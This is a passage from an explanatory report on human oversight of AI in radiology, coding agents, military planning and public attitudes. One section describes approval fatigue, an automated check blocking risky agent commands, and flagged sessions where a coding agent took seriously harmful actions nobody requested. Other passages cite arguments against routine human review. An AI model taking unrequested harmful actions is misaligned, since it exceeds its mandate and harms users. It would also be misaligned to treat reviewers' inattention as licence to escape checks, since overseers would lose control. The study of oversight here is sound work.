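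The lung specialists looked for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, on CT scans. Nodules appear as small white circles, but so do hundreds of normal blood vessels and bits of bone. When the AI marked a spot that a radiologist had not, she went back to the scan. She could scroll through the neighbouring slices, since a vessel continues from one to the next while a nodule stops abruptly. She could also change the contrast to judge how dense the spot was, and compare it with an older scan to see whether it had grown. Lebovitz and colleagues call these steps AI interrogation practices.

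The AI marked three areas that one radiologist had not flagged. After examining them, he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another radiologist dismissed two marks as pieces of bone that stuck out from the chest wall. The tool gave no explanation in either case, but the radiologists became more confident, including when they overruled it.

Lebovitz and colleagues considered several reasons for the difference between departments. The tools and the radiologists' attitudes to AI were similar across all three departments, and senior and junior staff used the tools in similar ways. The kind of image did differ. A CT scan is a stack of thin slices that a radiologist can examine from many angles, while a mammogram or an ordinary X-ray leaves less to explore. The lung tool also pointed to a precise place, so a radiologist who disagreed knew where to look. A bone age is a judgement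 about a whole image, so someone who disagrees with it by six months has no particular spot to check.

This agrees with Fok and Weld's argument that people benefit from advice they can verify. It also suggests why the allocators at Tapestry fared so differently from the lung radiologists, although both groups questioned an algorithm's output. The allocators questioned the rule, but they needed to know next week's demand to settle the matter. The radiologists could not question the model itself, so they examined the patient's scan, which they already had.

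The comparison is limited to one hospital. Each tool belonged to a single department, so other differences between the departments could have contributed. Lebovitz and colleagues observed how radiologists reached their diagnoses but did not check whether the diagnoses were right. Doctors who question an AI's results and feel more certain afterwards may still be wrong. The extra examination also took time that these radiologists could hardly spare, though one thought it "worth the extra time".

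### Approving and interrupting AI agents

AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, now produce records of how often people exercise control over them. The most detailed public figures are for Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for permission by default before each of these actions. Users could approve or reject the action, tell the program to stop asking, or interrupt it while it worked.

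Users gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience, according to The Decoder's report on a February 2026 Anthropic study. New users let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners.

These two trends are compatible. A user who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, because rejecting the next request has the same effect. A user who has turned the requests off can only watch and interrupt when needed. Experienced users seem to move from being in the loop to being on the loop, which was the Uber operator's position in Tempe.

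Anthropic describes the change as a steady accumulation of trust. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the company's study, includes the caveat that the program asks for approval by default, so some users may just have taken time to set it up the way they wanted. People who had bad experiences may also have given up long before their 750th session, which would make the experienced group look more trusting than the beginners even if nobody's trust had changed.

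Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Half of command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands through automatically, and nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click through by reflex, which it calls "approval fatigue", but the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish this. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of all commands. A user who rejected 3% of commands at random would approve 97% and provide almost no protection. To tell warranted trust from inattention, we would need to know which commands were dangerous.

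Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid software testers. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They also ran the same commands past "auto mode", an automated check that blocks actions it judges to be risky. The company's totals imply the following breakdown:

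| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone, because the testers caught just 5% of the commands that auto mode let through.

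The testers also became less careful as they went on, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. That looks like fatigue. But if the researchers did not randomize where the dangerous commands appeared, some of the decline could be due to differences between testers, because those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

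The testers had little at stake, since they were not working on their own projects and a dangerous command could not harm them. Real users have more to lose and may check more carefully. But even they may have little reason to, given the earlier inequality, *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and would destroy ten hours of work. Someone who catches 13.6% of such commands avoids an expected loss of about half a second per request, which is less than it takes to read one. Someone who reads carefully enough to catch 90% avoids about three seconds, which may still be less than the reading takes. On these assumptions, users are right to trust the agent with almost every command and not to read each request, and the requests give them very little protection.

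The trade-off changes if a mistake could do far more damage or harm people other than the user. Someone who approves a command that leaks customers' data does not suffer all the harm, so a choice that is sensible for the user may be bad for everyone else.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which mode to work in, and people with riskier projects may have preferred to approve actions themselves. Since the percentages cover only flagged sessions, they also depend on what else the systems flagged and do not measure the rate of harm across all sessions. Anthropic published all these results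 to justify making auto mode the default, which it did for most individual and team subscribers from August 2026.

The same users who approved nearly every command rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for a whole task. Some of these rejections were probably requests for changes and not signs of distrust, but they still show that users were willing to disagree with a plan. Plans come up far less often than commands, are written in ordinary language, and concern what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent does. Like the call workers in Allegheny County, users reviewing a plan have information of their own to compare it with. Most users have no comparable information when the agent asks to run a command.

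## How human checking uses up the time a machine saves

A user who reads every command before approving it loses some of the speed that made the agent useful. The US Army and DARPA met the same problem in their System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit (SESU) programme, which simulated a future company of 200 to 300 soldiers with swarms of drones and ground robots. Real soldiers commanded the simulated swarms, which could recognise threats and deal with them unaided. According to Breaking Defense, an expert on the programme told an Army conference in 2020 that the humans "constantly want to interrupt them".

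Interruptions cause three problems, by this account. The first is delay, because sending a person a picture of a target and waiting for approval takes "an eternity at machine speed", the expert said. Second, approval depends on a communications link. A robot that needs permission to fire cannot fire if the enemy jams its signal, and the link has to carry a clear picture or video, because nobody can make an informed decision from a line of text. Third, an AI that does only what people tell it will never try tactics that people would not think of. A senior Army scientist at the conference said that AI had discovered "some very tricky and interesting tactics" on its own, although most of the strange ideas that AI tries in simulated conflicts fail.

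This evidence is thin because it comes from one panellist, whom reporters could not name under the conference's rules. He gave no figures for how often soldiers interrupted or how much time they lost, and he did not say why they interrupted or whether they were right to. Smithsonian magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* adds that the delays made units lose to units with less human involvement. But the Breaking Defense report it relies on contains only a prediction: "If we slow the AI to human speed…we're going to lose."

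### The arithmetic of checking

The average time per decision, with checking included, is

*m* + *s* × *r* + *w*

where *m* is the machine's own time, *s* is the share of outputs that people review, *r* is the time each review takes, and *w* is the average time spent on rework, which means correcting or replacing bad outputs. The speed-up is the time a decision took before the machine arrived, divided by this total.

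In a 2025 experiment called DASH-2, the US Air Force compared how people and machines planned strikes on a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), staff produced 3 plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced 10 in about 8 seconds. Staff therefore took about 320 seconds per plan and the AI tools about 0.8, a 400-fold difference.

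Suppose a person then spends 60 seconds checking each AI plan. Each plan now takes 60.8 seconds, and the speed-up falls from 400 to about 5. If the person checks only half of the plans, the speed-up is about 10. When people check every plan, a faster machine hardly helps, since cutting the AI's time from 0.8 seconds to zero would raise the speed-up only from 5.26 to 5.33.

Rework reduces the gain further. If one plan in five is unusable and staff take their usual 320 seconds to replace it, the average time per plan rises by 64 seconds and the speed-up drops to about 2.6 times. Extra plans also take time to check. Checking all ten AI plans for a minute each takes ten minutes, so a commander who used to wait 16 minutes for three options saves only about six minutes.

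Checking had some value in DASH-2, because some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather, so a 60-second check might have missed them. Major General Robert Claude, who described the results to reporters, did not say how many plans were flawed. He said the developers had only two weeks to build their tools, and he expected later versions to make fewer mistakes. The Air Force said that in DASH-1, earlier that summer, AI had made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made. The 400-fold figure may also compare the AI's drafts with people's finished plans, since staff planners presumably check their plans as they write them.

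The formula counts working time, not waiting time. A hospital can clear a backlog of scans sooner by hiring more reviewers, but a second reviewer doesn't shorten the wait for a robot that needs permission to fire.

### Measured times in radiology and programming

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, timed 227 radiologists as they read chest X-rays of past patients. For some X-rays, the radiologists also saw an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was. They took 2.79 minutes per patient on average, and seeing the AI's estimates added about 4%, or roughly seven seconds. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their average accuracy.

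The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but Agarwal and colleagues conclude that they gave it too little weight and also treated it as independent evidence, although it was based on the same image. If a faint shadow makes a radiologist suspect fluid in the lungs, and the same shadow raises the AI's estimate too, that estimate adds less than an independent opinion would. The AI's help improved decisions when it rated a disease very unlikely and made them worse when its estimate was uncertain. It saved no time because the radiologists still read every X-ray in full.

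Trusting an AI more does not necessarily make people faster. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced a tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings at first but only 12% by the second year. Their diagnostic speed stayed about the same, but the number of these scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, which could have hidden an improvement.

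AI slowed some experienced programmers down in early 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in large projects they had worked on for five years on average, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

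Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, including about 11 minutes of review and cleanup. Without those 11 minutes, it would still have taken about 108, so checking explains only part of the delay. The developers also spent time writing prompts, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

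Those tools are now well out of date. METR, the research organisation that ran the trial, began another with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new ones, though both results are compatible with no effect. The true saving is probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid having to do them without AI. One said he or she avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR considers the results very weak evidence of the saving's size.

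In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent estimated a threefold increase in speed. Developers in the first trial had misjudged even whether AI was saving them time, which is a reason to doubt such estimates. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller increases in the value of their work than any other group.

When AI does make programmers faster, their colleagues have more to check. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague usually reviews. By April 2026, each active developer was producing about twice as many as in early 2025. The company's total had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing had grown only 1.5-fold.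 The shares that He and colleagues report imply roughly the following, for every 100 pull requests in early 2025:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. Automated reviewers checked many of these, as their coverage rose from about 19% of changes to 84%. In terms of the formula, the company kept its speed by reducing *s*, the share of changes that people reviewed, and probably also *r*, since more of the remaining reviews were approvals without comment. AI-written changes that people did review took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same author.

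The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. But the share could also have stayed flat if the problems were slow to appear, such as developers not understanding the code well enough to maintain it.

Other programmers have also cut back on review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects whose code is public on GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, but fewer than 30% of those from "fleet operators", who appear to automate their work heavily. The fleet operators' review rate was already about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so the agents can account for only part of the difference.

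### Distrust, rules and real errors

People sometimes check a machine's work because they distrust it, even though the machine is right. One of the older panellists at the Army conference recalled getting a digital calculator for the first time in the 1970s and double-checking everything on a slide rule for months. If the calculator made no mistakes, the checking provided only reassurance. A convincing explanation or a good record of test results might have shortened it.

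Neither would have much helped the developers in METR's first trial. They rejected most of the AI's suggestions and often had to make major changes to the ones they kept, because the AI lacked information about their projects' unwritten conventions. An explanation might help a developer reject bad code sooner, but it would not make the code usable.

Other delays come from rules and would remain even if everyone trusted the machine. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, writes that American pilots waited about five minutes for permission to strike in Iraq in the early 2000s, but up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. He attributes such differences to how restrictive the rules were, and an AI pilot would have had to wait too. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains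 that Germany's breast-screening programme requires two radiologists to read each mammogram independently. While that rule stands, the second reading is required however good the AI is.

Distrust may be one reason rules require people to check a machine's work. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that regulators and medical insurers have been reluctant to approve or cover AI that reads scans without a radiologist. Better evidence of safety could persuade them, but an explanation with each scan would probably be less persuasive, since they are judging the system as a whole.

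The soldiers in SESU could belong in any of these groups. They may have distrusted the robots, followed their training or seen the swarm make a mistake. Without knowing which, the Army could not tell whether to explain the robots better, change its rules or fix the software.

### Whether fast review is worth having

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues against routine human review of AI work. It says that verifying or redoing the work defeats much of the purpose of using AI, but that a person who does neither has little reason to be there. Its main example is computer security. According to an industry tracker, the average time between the announcement of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it fell from about a year in 2021 to less than a day in 2026. An AI can now find a flaw and write a repair, but attackers may get in before a person approves it.

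The effect of a review delay depends on how long the review takes compared with the time available. A ten-minute review makes little difference when an attacker needs most of a day, but it could decide the outcome when an attacker needs only a few minutes, as the tracker's projections suggest will be the case by 2028.

ARI, an American policy group, worries more about reviews that are too quick. It argues that people who supervise fast weapons approve the machine's choices without properly checking them, and that autonomy is most useful when there are many decisions and little time, which is also when supervision is hardest. It wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could get waivers, and defences that must react instantly would be exempt.

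If a person spent five seconds checking each plan in DASH-2, the machine would keep most of its advantage, with a speed-up of about 55 times. But hardly anyone could spot the wrong choice of sensor in five seconds, and even a minute was not enough for the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado.

The number of decisions may be a weaker excuse for shallow review than it appears. Steckler reports that Maven, the US military's targeting software, raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and then to 5,000 after it incorporated Anthropic's Claude. At 5,000 a day, one reviewer working around the clock would have 17 seconds per target, but American forces struck far fewer than that, about 13,000 in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken about 57 hours of work a day, which seven or eight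 people could do in eight-hour shifts. Some strikes could not have waited ten minutes, and some may have needed far longer review, but the number of targets alone did not rule out careful review.

Both sides object to a review that adds delay and catches no mistakes. An article in The Cipher Brief proposes either slowing the system until people can check it properly, or admitting that it is autonomous and designing safeguards to match. The choice would depend partly on whether a mistake could be undone. Smithsonian magazine quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, as warning that partial human oversight would "evaporate almost immediately under the pressure of war". He suggests allowing full autonomy in a few large systems and banning it in weapons aimed at people.

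Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, note that verifying a new tool can at first use up the time it saves. A military that adopted the tool for speed may then stop verifying it before learning how reliable it is.

### Limits set in advance and selective review

People can avoid reviewing each action by deciding beforehand what the machine may do. Warships have long carried Phalanx guns, which can shoot down incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, but only under conditions that people have defined. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that, after a wargame with executives from 14 technology companies, the head of Army Cyber Command asked his staff to work out a "risk acceptance continuum", which could give AI agents more freedom as attacks became faster and more dangerous.

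Limits set in advance remove both the delay and the need for a link to a human controller, but they shift the risk of error to the people who write them. The Patriot's overly broad criteria, for example, were in place long before the Tornado appeared. Such limits therefore suit situations that people can describe well beforehand. A missile approaching a ship is easier to define than a fighter in a crowded street.

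Another arrangement is to review only the uncertain cases. Suppose that 10 of every 100 AI battle plans are flawed, that a 60-second check always finds the flaw, and that the AI can mark a fifth of its plans as doubtful. If 8 of the 10 flawed plans are among those it marks, the results (leaving out rework) would be:

| Plans checked | Speed-up | Flawed plans missed, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 10 |
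| The fifth marked as doubtful | 25 | 2 |
| Half, chosen at random | 10 | 5 |
| All | 5 | 0 |

Checking the fifth of plans that the AI marks as doubtful is faster and safer than checking a random half. But this depends on the AI marking its flawed plans as doubtful. If the flawed plans were spread evenly across all the plans, checking the marked fifth would miss eight of them.

Agarwal and colleagues used their X-ray data to calculate how a hospital could best divide cases between radiologists and AI. They considered one finding at a time and valued a radiologist's reading at $10. If missing a disease is very costly, radiologists should read about 51% of the X-rays and the AI should decide the rest alone. That would save about $4.90 per patient and produce fewer costly errors than having radiologists read everything. If missing a disease costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every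 case.

In most of the cases that go to a radiologist, the best plan is to hide the AI's estimate, because many of these estimates are uncertain and uncertain estimates made the radiologists' decisions worse. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the paper, has argued more generally for separate roles for AI and radiologists, though he said in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* that no system can yet do the full range of a senior trainee's work. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would behave as they did in the experiment, but they might read differently if they knew that every case they received was hard.

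The best test of selective review in practice is MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme. In the comparison group, each mammogram had the standard double reading by two radiologists. In the other group, software sorted the mammograms by risk, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. One radiologist read each low- or intermediate-risk mammogram, and two read each high-risk one. The software also gave the radiologists advice.

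| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings per 100 mammograms (calculated) | about 110 | 200 |

About 90% of the mammograms were each read by one radiologist instead of two, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. For every 100 mammograms, 90 single readings and 10 double readings make 110 readings instead of 200. This 45% reduction is close to the 44% fall in workload that the trial reported. So the saving came from removing second readings. Radiologists still looked at every mammogram and did not need to read any faster.

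Finding more cancers may not be entirely beneficial if the additional ones would never have caused harm. A better measure is interval cancers, which women discover between screenings. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, reports 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial aimed only to show that AI-supported reading was no worse. Still, the evidence that people can do less checking without losing safety is much stronger here than in the military examples.

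MASAI cannot show whether the sorting or the advice found the additional cancers, because the AI group had both. Its saving would also differ with other settings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that whoever runs the system determines the saving by choosing the risk level at which a mammogram gets a second reader, and cites a Danish simulation with a saving of 62.6%. A saving above 50% compared with two readers for every mammogram generally means that some mammograms have no human reader, which is a bigger step than the Swedish programme took.

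### Whether explanations shorten a check

An explanation saves a reviewer time only if it shortens the rest of the check by more than the time it takes to read. If a battle plan's explanation takes 15 seconds to read and cuts the rest of the check from 60 seconds to 30, the speed-up rises from about 5 to 7. If it cuts the rest of the check only to 50 seconds, the speed-up falls slightly, to 4.9. A list of the AI's assumptions about weather and sensors might save time because an experienced planner could see a mismatch at a glance, but a page of general reasoning probably would not.

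None of the timings in this section compares the same advice with and without an explanation. The closest evidence is about other kinds of extra information, which made little difference to speed. In a mammography experiment described in *ESR Essentials*, radiologists took 146 seconds per case on their own and 149 with AI support, while the share of cancers they detected rose from 83% to 86%. Agarwal and colleagues found that seeing a patient's medical history also slowed radiologists down but made them more accurate.

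People can also save time by relying on an explanation instead of checking the verdict. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the people who read less of the evidence when they had explanations probably finished sooner, but they were no better at rejecting wrong verdicts. A manager who measured only review times would see an improvement.

One scientist at the Army conference complained of "an over-emphasis on explainability", which he thought would severely limit what AI could do. His objection applies if an AI is restricted to reasoning that people can follow, because that might rule out the unexpected tactics that the Army's researchers admired. Adding an explanation to an unrestricted system avoids this limit, but the explanation may not reflect how the system reached its decision, and a reviewer who relies on it may check the wrong thing.

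According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said that AI review improved quality and speed, and some used it to understand a change or decide which parts needed attention. But those who used it reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. This may be because the developers with the most to review were the most likely to use AI, or because AI users spent the time they saved reviewing more code.

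## What the public says and what it uses: surveys, citizens' juries and adoption

Patients, job applicants and pedestrians can rarely check or overrule a machine's output, but their objections can still keep the machine out of use. Researchers have four main ways to find out what these people will accept.

A survey can show how common an opinion is, but it usually doesn't make people choose between features, so they can call both accuracy and explanation "extremely important". In a forced-choice study, people repeatedly pick between two invented systems, and researchers calculate from the choices how much each feature matters to them. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a forced-choice study from Singapore, acknowledges that people may choose differently in real life and may simplify a hard comparison.

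In a citizens' jury, a small group spends several days hearing experts and deliberating before it votes. The result shows what people think once they know something about the subject, but a few dozen jurors cannot represent a whole country precisely. Adoption records show what people did when their own money or safety was at stake, but not why.

### When explanation costs accuracy

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 Americans read about 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was for each system to be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 5 out of 5 for an AI that reviews parole cases and 2 for one that organises pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between systems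 that made decisions themselves and systems that only advised a person. Two further samples, matched to the American and British populations, gave average ratings of about 3.7.

The researchers then varied the stakes in five scenarios: allocating vaccines, sending help after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and giving out standby seats on flights. People rated explanations 0.85 points more important when the stakes were high, and 0.49 points more important when the vaccines, jobs or seats were scarce. In another study, people wanted explanations almost as much from an AI that was right 90% of the time as from one that was right 60% of the time.

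These ratings didn't require a trade-off, so Nussberger and colleagues next asked people to make one. Participants moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. Two groups of Americans, of 112 and 1,344 people, favoured accuracy on average, and did so more strongly when the stakes were high, which was also when people had rated explanations most important.

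This preference was modest, however. The reported statistics imply that the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, even though one end of the slider described a useless AI, so some people probably did not take the labels literally. The effect of stakes was also extremely small in the larger group, where participants read that stakes could be low or high but each judged cases at only one level. Nussberger and colleagues point out that the instructions may have favoured accuracy by defining it as making fewer mistakes.

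### Two citizens' juries

Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, gave people more time to think. In February 2019, two juries of 18 people, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each met for five days. The organisers chose jurors who roughly matched the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and paid them £500 each. An independent panel checked the materials for bias. The jurors heard from expert witnesses, some neutral and some arguing for a position, then voted on which of three systems to use in each of four situations.

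| System the jurors preferred, of 36 votes | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney transplants | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation, less accurate than a human expert | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| No explanation, more accurate than an expert | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the two medical cases, jurors overwhelmingly chose accuracy over explanation. One juror compared getting a kidney match to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls were drawn. In criminal justice, the least accurate system got the most votes. Jurors who favoured explanations said that explanations help people improve their future prospects and help others find and correct bias.

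A likely reason for this difference is that patients and doctors agree on what a right answer is, and a patient mainly wants to get it. In recruitment, "accurate" may mean reproducing past hiring decisions, which could have been unfair. A rejected applicant can also use an explanation to improve her next application, while a stroke patient has little use for an account of how the AI read the scan. Stakes alone cannot explain the difference, since criminal justice and stroke care can both change a life.

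The juries and the slider studies conflict less than they seem to. Parole had the highest rating for explanation in Nussberger and colleagues' first study, but the researchers left it out of the scenarios in which people had to give up accuracy. If they had included it, they might have found the same exception as the juries.

The recruitment result is less certain than the others. Fourteen of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle system, but the Manchester jurors split equally between all three. The middle system was also a natural compromise for anyone who could not decide.

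### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent forced-choice studies vary accuracy and explanation separately, so a system can be both accurate and explained. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked them to choose which system in each pair they would rather have evaluate them.

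| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that people chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 |
| A rejected applicant can have a human look again | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Gives a "meaningful explanation" | 12.8 |
| Has an independent audit for bias | 6.8 |

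An increase of 12.8 points means that people chose about 56% of the systems that gave an explanation and 44% of those that did not. Explanation had less than half the effect of the reduction in errors or of having a human make the decision. The phrase "meaningful explanation" implied a good one, so a real explanation might matter less.

People did not value explanations or the right to a second look more in systems that made more mistakes, which suggests they did not want these features mainly to catch mistakes. Wang and colleagues think applicants may value such features partly as a sign of fair treatment. Some people may also have just counted the favourable rows on the screen, which would produce the same result.

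Certification can also attract people, as Babic and colleagues' argument about medicines would predict. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026), 3,000 Americans chose between imaginary clinic visits in which an AI diagnosed a rash. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration raised the chance that people chose a visit by 11 percentage points, as did certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group. The presence of a clinician raised it by 18 points. Performance mattered most. People were 33 points more likely to choose a visit if the AI outperformed a specialist than if it did worse than a general practitioner. None of the visits offered an explanation, so the study cannot show whether people would have preferred an explanation to a certificate.

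Dermatology patients seem to contradict the British jurors. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, Haggenmüller and colleagues found that explainability accounted for 26.6% of the weight in these patients' choices and accuracy for 20.6%. About 42% said they would not rely on an AI if neither they nor their clinician could trace its decisions. But such weights depend on the options that researchers offer. If the least accurate system is nearly as good as the best, people can sensibly give more weight to something else. The jurors had to choose between systems that performed worse than human experts and systems that performed better.

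People also want explanations when these don't make the AI less accurate. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI should reason more like people, describes a survey in which 86.6% of participants could imagine preferring an AI that reasoned like a thoughtful person and accurately described its reasoning, provided it was as accurate as the alternatives. Most participants considered accuracy essential.

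The public may care less about speed than the organisations that buy these systems do. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use* reports an experiment in which Americans chose between AI programs for deciding welfare claims. The programs cut the waiting time by up to 50% and increased the chance of a wrong rejection by up to 50%. When people answered from their own perspective, the increase in wrong rejections influenced their choices about four times as much as the cut in waiting time.

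### The doctor as a black box

People who demand an explanation from a machine often accept advice from a doctor whose reasoning they don't understand either. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) asked people to rate how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm checks skin for cancer, then to explain the process, and then to rate their understanding again. People lowered their ratings more for the doctor than for the algorithm, showing that they had overestimated how well they understood the doctor's reasoning.

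One reason, according to *The effect of subjective understanding on patients’ trust in AI*, is that people assume others think as they do, and assume this more readily about a human than about a machine. A patient may imagine how she would examine a mole and suppose that her dermatologist does something similar.

In further experiments, Cadario and colleagues found that a short description of how the algorithm worked made people more willing to use it. An advertisement for a skin-cancer app also attracted more clicks when it included an explanation. This is good evidence that explanations can raise acceptance among people who have never used a system. But a feeling of understanding was enough to produce the effect, and people's feeling that they understood doctors was mistaken. A developer could give people the same feeling about a bad algorithm.

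In *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth*, an interview study of AI health apps, several people said they did not need to know the reasons for a recommendation as long as it seemed reasonable. One said, "If the conclusion isn't outrageous and I think it's useful, I'll do it." That is a workable test for advice about sleep or exercise, but a wrong diagnosis can also seem reasonable.

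### How much people say they trust AI

The largest recent survey, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. It found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems, although 66% used AI regularly. Trust was higher in emerging economies (57%) than in advanced ones (39%).

*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with AI in their own healthcare for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Hospital patients in several countries seem much keener. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025), 62% of about 12,700 patients were positive about health facilities that use AI to help with diagnosis.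 The two groups live in different countries, but the wording may also matter, because a doctor can still be involved when AI helps with a diagnosis.

Yam and colleagues found that people care a great deal about that doctor. For patient translation, 52% of respondents would accept AI if a human did a final review, and another 26% would let it work alone. Only 5% would let AI decide insurance claims alone, and 46% wanted it to have no part in them. These answers show what reassures people but not whether the review works, and the earlier experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that it always would.

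Despite their familiarity with AI, young Americans have become more pessimistic about its use in healthcare. The share of Americans under 30 who expected AI to worsen patients' health rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026, while adults aged 65 and over became more optimistic.

### Fear of driverless cars

Surveys about cars show a similar gap between knowledge and confidence. According to *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), by the market research company J.D. Power, 58% of American vehicle owners could correctly identify full automation in April 2026, up from 43% in 2024, but the company's index of public confidence stayed at 39 out of 100. Fewer than one in four owners felt comfortable riding in a fully self-driving vehicle. This is only weak evidence against the value of explanation, because people can know what full automation means without knowing how a car makes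 its decisions.

Trust also depended on the task. Of the 2,898 people surveyed, 54% had high trust in a self-driving car to pick up food and 31% to transport children. Only 16% were comfortable sharing the road with driverless semi-trucks, which they would encounter whether they agreed to or not.

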